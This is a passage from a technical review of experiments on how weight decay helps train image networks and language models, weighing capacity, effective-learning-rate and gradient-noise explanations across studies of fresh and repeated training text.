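Norm-bias matched or beat weight decay every time. On CIFAR-100, it raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 74.66% to 75.90%. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that weight decay is unlikely to help because smaller norms are better.

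The first three rows are weak evidence against the capacity view, because normalisation layers remove most of the norm's effect on the function. Norm-bias also holds the norm steady, which stops the effective learning rate from falling as it would without a penalty. The last two rows are a fairer test. Fixup is a way of choosing initial weights that lets a ResNet train without normalisation layers. The Fixup network's final norm was 24.51 with weight decay and 31.62 with norm-bias. But the gains in these rows are only 0.13 and 0.18 percentage points, each about 1.6 standard errors, so they could be due to chance. The Fixup network's gain of 0.5 points on CIFAR-100 is no clearer, at about 1.5 standard errors.

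The experiments without normalisation layers therefore show that a somewhat larger norm does no harm, but not that it helps. They also compare raw norms, and a network with larger weights can have larger margins too, so its normalised margin isn't necessarily smaller. The Fixup network performed at chance without any penalty, so in that case the penalty mainly helped by making training work at all.

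### Equal norms, different test errors

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared networks with the same final weight norm in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023). They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with the same weight decay but different learning rates. After 250 epochs they lowered the learning rate to 0.001 in every run. The runs also ended with the same training loss, and therefore the same penalised loss, but only those that began with a large learning rate reached the lowest test error.

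D'Angelo and colleagues propose that decay helps by keeping SGD noisy. Once a network without decay fits its training data, its growing weights make the gradients fade, and with them the noise that comes from using a few examples at a time. Decay limits the growth, so at a large learning rate the loss levels off above zero and the noise persists. They conjecture that this noise steers training as if the loss contained an extra term,

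ησ² ‖J‖²,

where σ measures the strength of the noise and J describes how the network's outputs change with its weights. The mechanism doesn't require normalisation layers, although they found that it works faster with them.

If this is right, weight decay (λ) and the learning rate (η) should act together. On Tiny-ImageNet, networks with the same product ηλ had similar test errors, and the best product was about 0.005. The balance equation for normalised layers also contains this product, so the result fits the effective-learning-rate account as well. The evidence for the extra term is less consistent. J kept shrinking as the product increased, but test error fell and then rose. The relation between J and the learning rate also reversed when weight averaging during training was replaced by lowering the learning rate at the end.

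The experiment shows that the weight norm and training loss together don't determine test error, so it rules out the simplest version of the classical account. But normalisation layers limit this test too. Two ResNets with equal weight norms can have very different normalised margins, so the experiment doesn't refute explanations based on margins.

*The activity-weight duality in feed forward neural networks* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion. It separates the factors that determine the gap in loss and attributes the benefit of weight decay mostly to the smaller size of the solution. But this conclusion comes from analysing the gap, not from an experiment that changes the norm while keeping the rest of training the same.

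### Language models trained on fresh text

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it passes over its training text only once, every batch is new to it, so its loss on a batch just before training on it is a test loss, and the model can hardly overfit. D'Angelo and colleagues confirmed this with a 124-million-weight GPT-2, whose generalisation gap was close to zero even without weight decay.

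Weight decay with a strength of 0.1 or 0.3 still lowered the final training loss, although the loss was higher than without decay for much of the run. D'Angelo and colleagues explain this by a higher effective learning rate, which helps the model move away from its initial weights but makes each step noisier. The noise keeps the loss higher until the schedule lowers the learning rate near the end, when the extra progress becomes visible.

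For Adam-type optimisers the effective rate is roughly η/ρ rather than η/ρ², because the length of a step hardly depends on the size of the gradient. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a model without decay and adjusted its learning rate so that η/ρ matched that of a run with decay. The two loss curves matched throughout. Unlike the rescaling experiment on image networks, this one left the weights large, so the match is evidence that weight decay works through the effective rate rather than through smaller weights themselves.

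The match worked only with 32-bit numbers. The matched runs diverged in bfloat16, a 16-bit format standard for training language models. In a separate experiment with longer passages of text and a learning rate of 0.001, every bfloat16 run without decay diverged late in training, while runs with decay stayed stable. Keeping weights small can therefore help for a numerical reason unrelated to capacity.

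### Language models trained on repeated text

Overfitting returns when a model trains on the same text many times, and researchers have found that weight decay much stronger than the usual 0.1 helps. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tuning the decay, learning rate and number of passes together.

| Weights in the model | 150 million | 300 million | 600 million | 1.4 billion |
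|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight decay | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Passes over the text | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

At a learning rate of 0.001, a decay of 0.1 removes 0.01% of each weight per step, and a decay of 3.2 removes 0.32%. The largest model did worse than the one with 600 million weights under the usual decay, but when the decay was tuned, the loss kept falling as the models grew. When Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of several models, however, less decay and more passes over the data worked better, even though each model overfitted more.

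Other groups found the same pattern. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that a decay of 0.1 did not prevent overfitting in ordinary language models, and that results improved steadily up to 0.5, the highest value tested. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reduced the test loss of a 257-million-weight model on 100 million tokens from 3.88 to 3.42 by raising the decay, but they also retuned the learning rate and the number of passes, which may explain some of the improvement. When they raised the decay without retuning the other settings for a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens, the loss fell from 3.60 to 3.48.

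The most controlled comparison comes from Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. They trained hundreds of models with decay of 0.1 or 1.0 and kept the learning rate and batch size the same. In the simplest version of their formula, repeating the text adds

P · R · N/U

to the loss, where R is the number of extra passes, N the number of weights and U the number of unique tokens. Stronger decay reduced the coefficient P by about 70%. But it also raised the loss after a single pass, at every computing budget.

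The better setting therefore depends on how much computation is available for a given amount of text. With 250 million unique tokens, the formula predicts that strong decay overtakes the usual setting at about 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. At 10¹⁹ operations, with each setting at its own recommended model size and number of passes, strong decay gave a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 20.34, compared with 23.13 for the usual setting. With 500 million tokens and the same budget, the usual setting was slightly better, at 18.52 compared with 18.75.

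A decay of 1.0 made the model worse on fresh text and better on repeated text, as one would expect from classical regularisation, which gives up some fit to reduce memorisation. This counts against the broadest claim by D'Angelo and colleagues, that decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer". It doesn't show that smaller weights are the cause, though, because a decay of 1.0 also raises the effective learning rate and so makes training noisier. Training on repeated text without decay but at the same effective learning rate, as D'Angelo and colleagues did for fresh text, would help to show whether smaller weights are responsible.

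Noise does seem to matter. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on repeated passes over a billion tokens and also tuned the batch size. The test loss was 2.977 with batches of 64 sequences and 3.124 with batches of 512. Tuning the decay was important with large batches, but with batches of 64 a strength of 0.3 remained best however often the text was repeated. Smaller batches make the gradients noisier, so noise and decay may partly replace each other. That fits the idea that decay works by sustaining noise, although any other regulariser might also reduce the need for decay.
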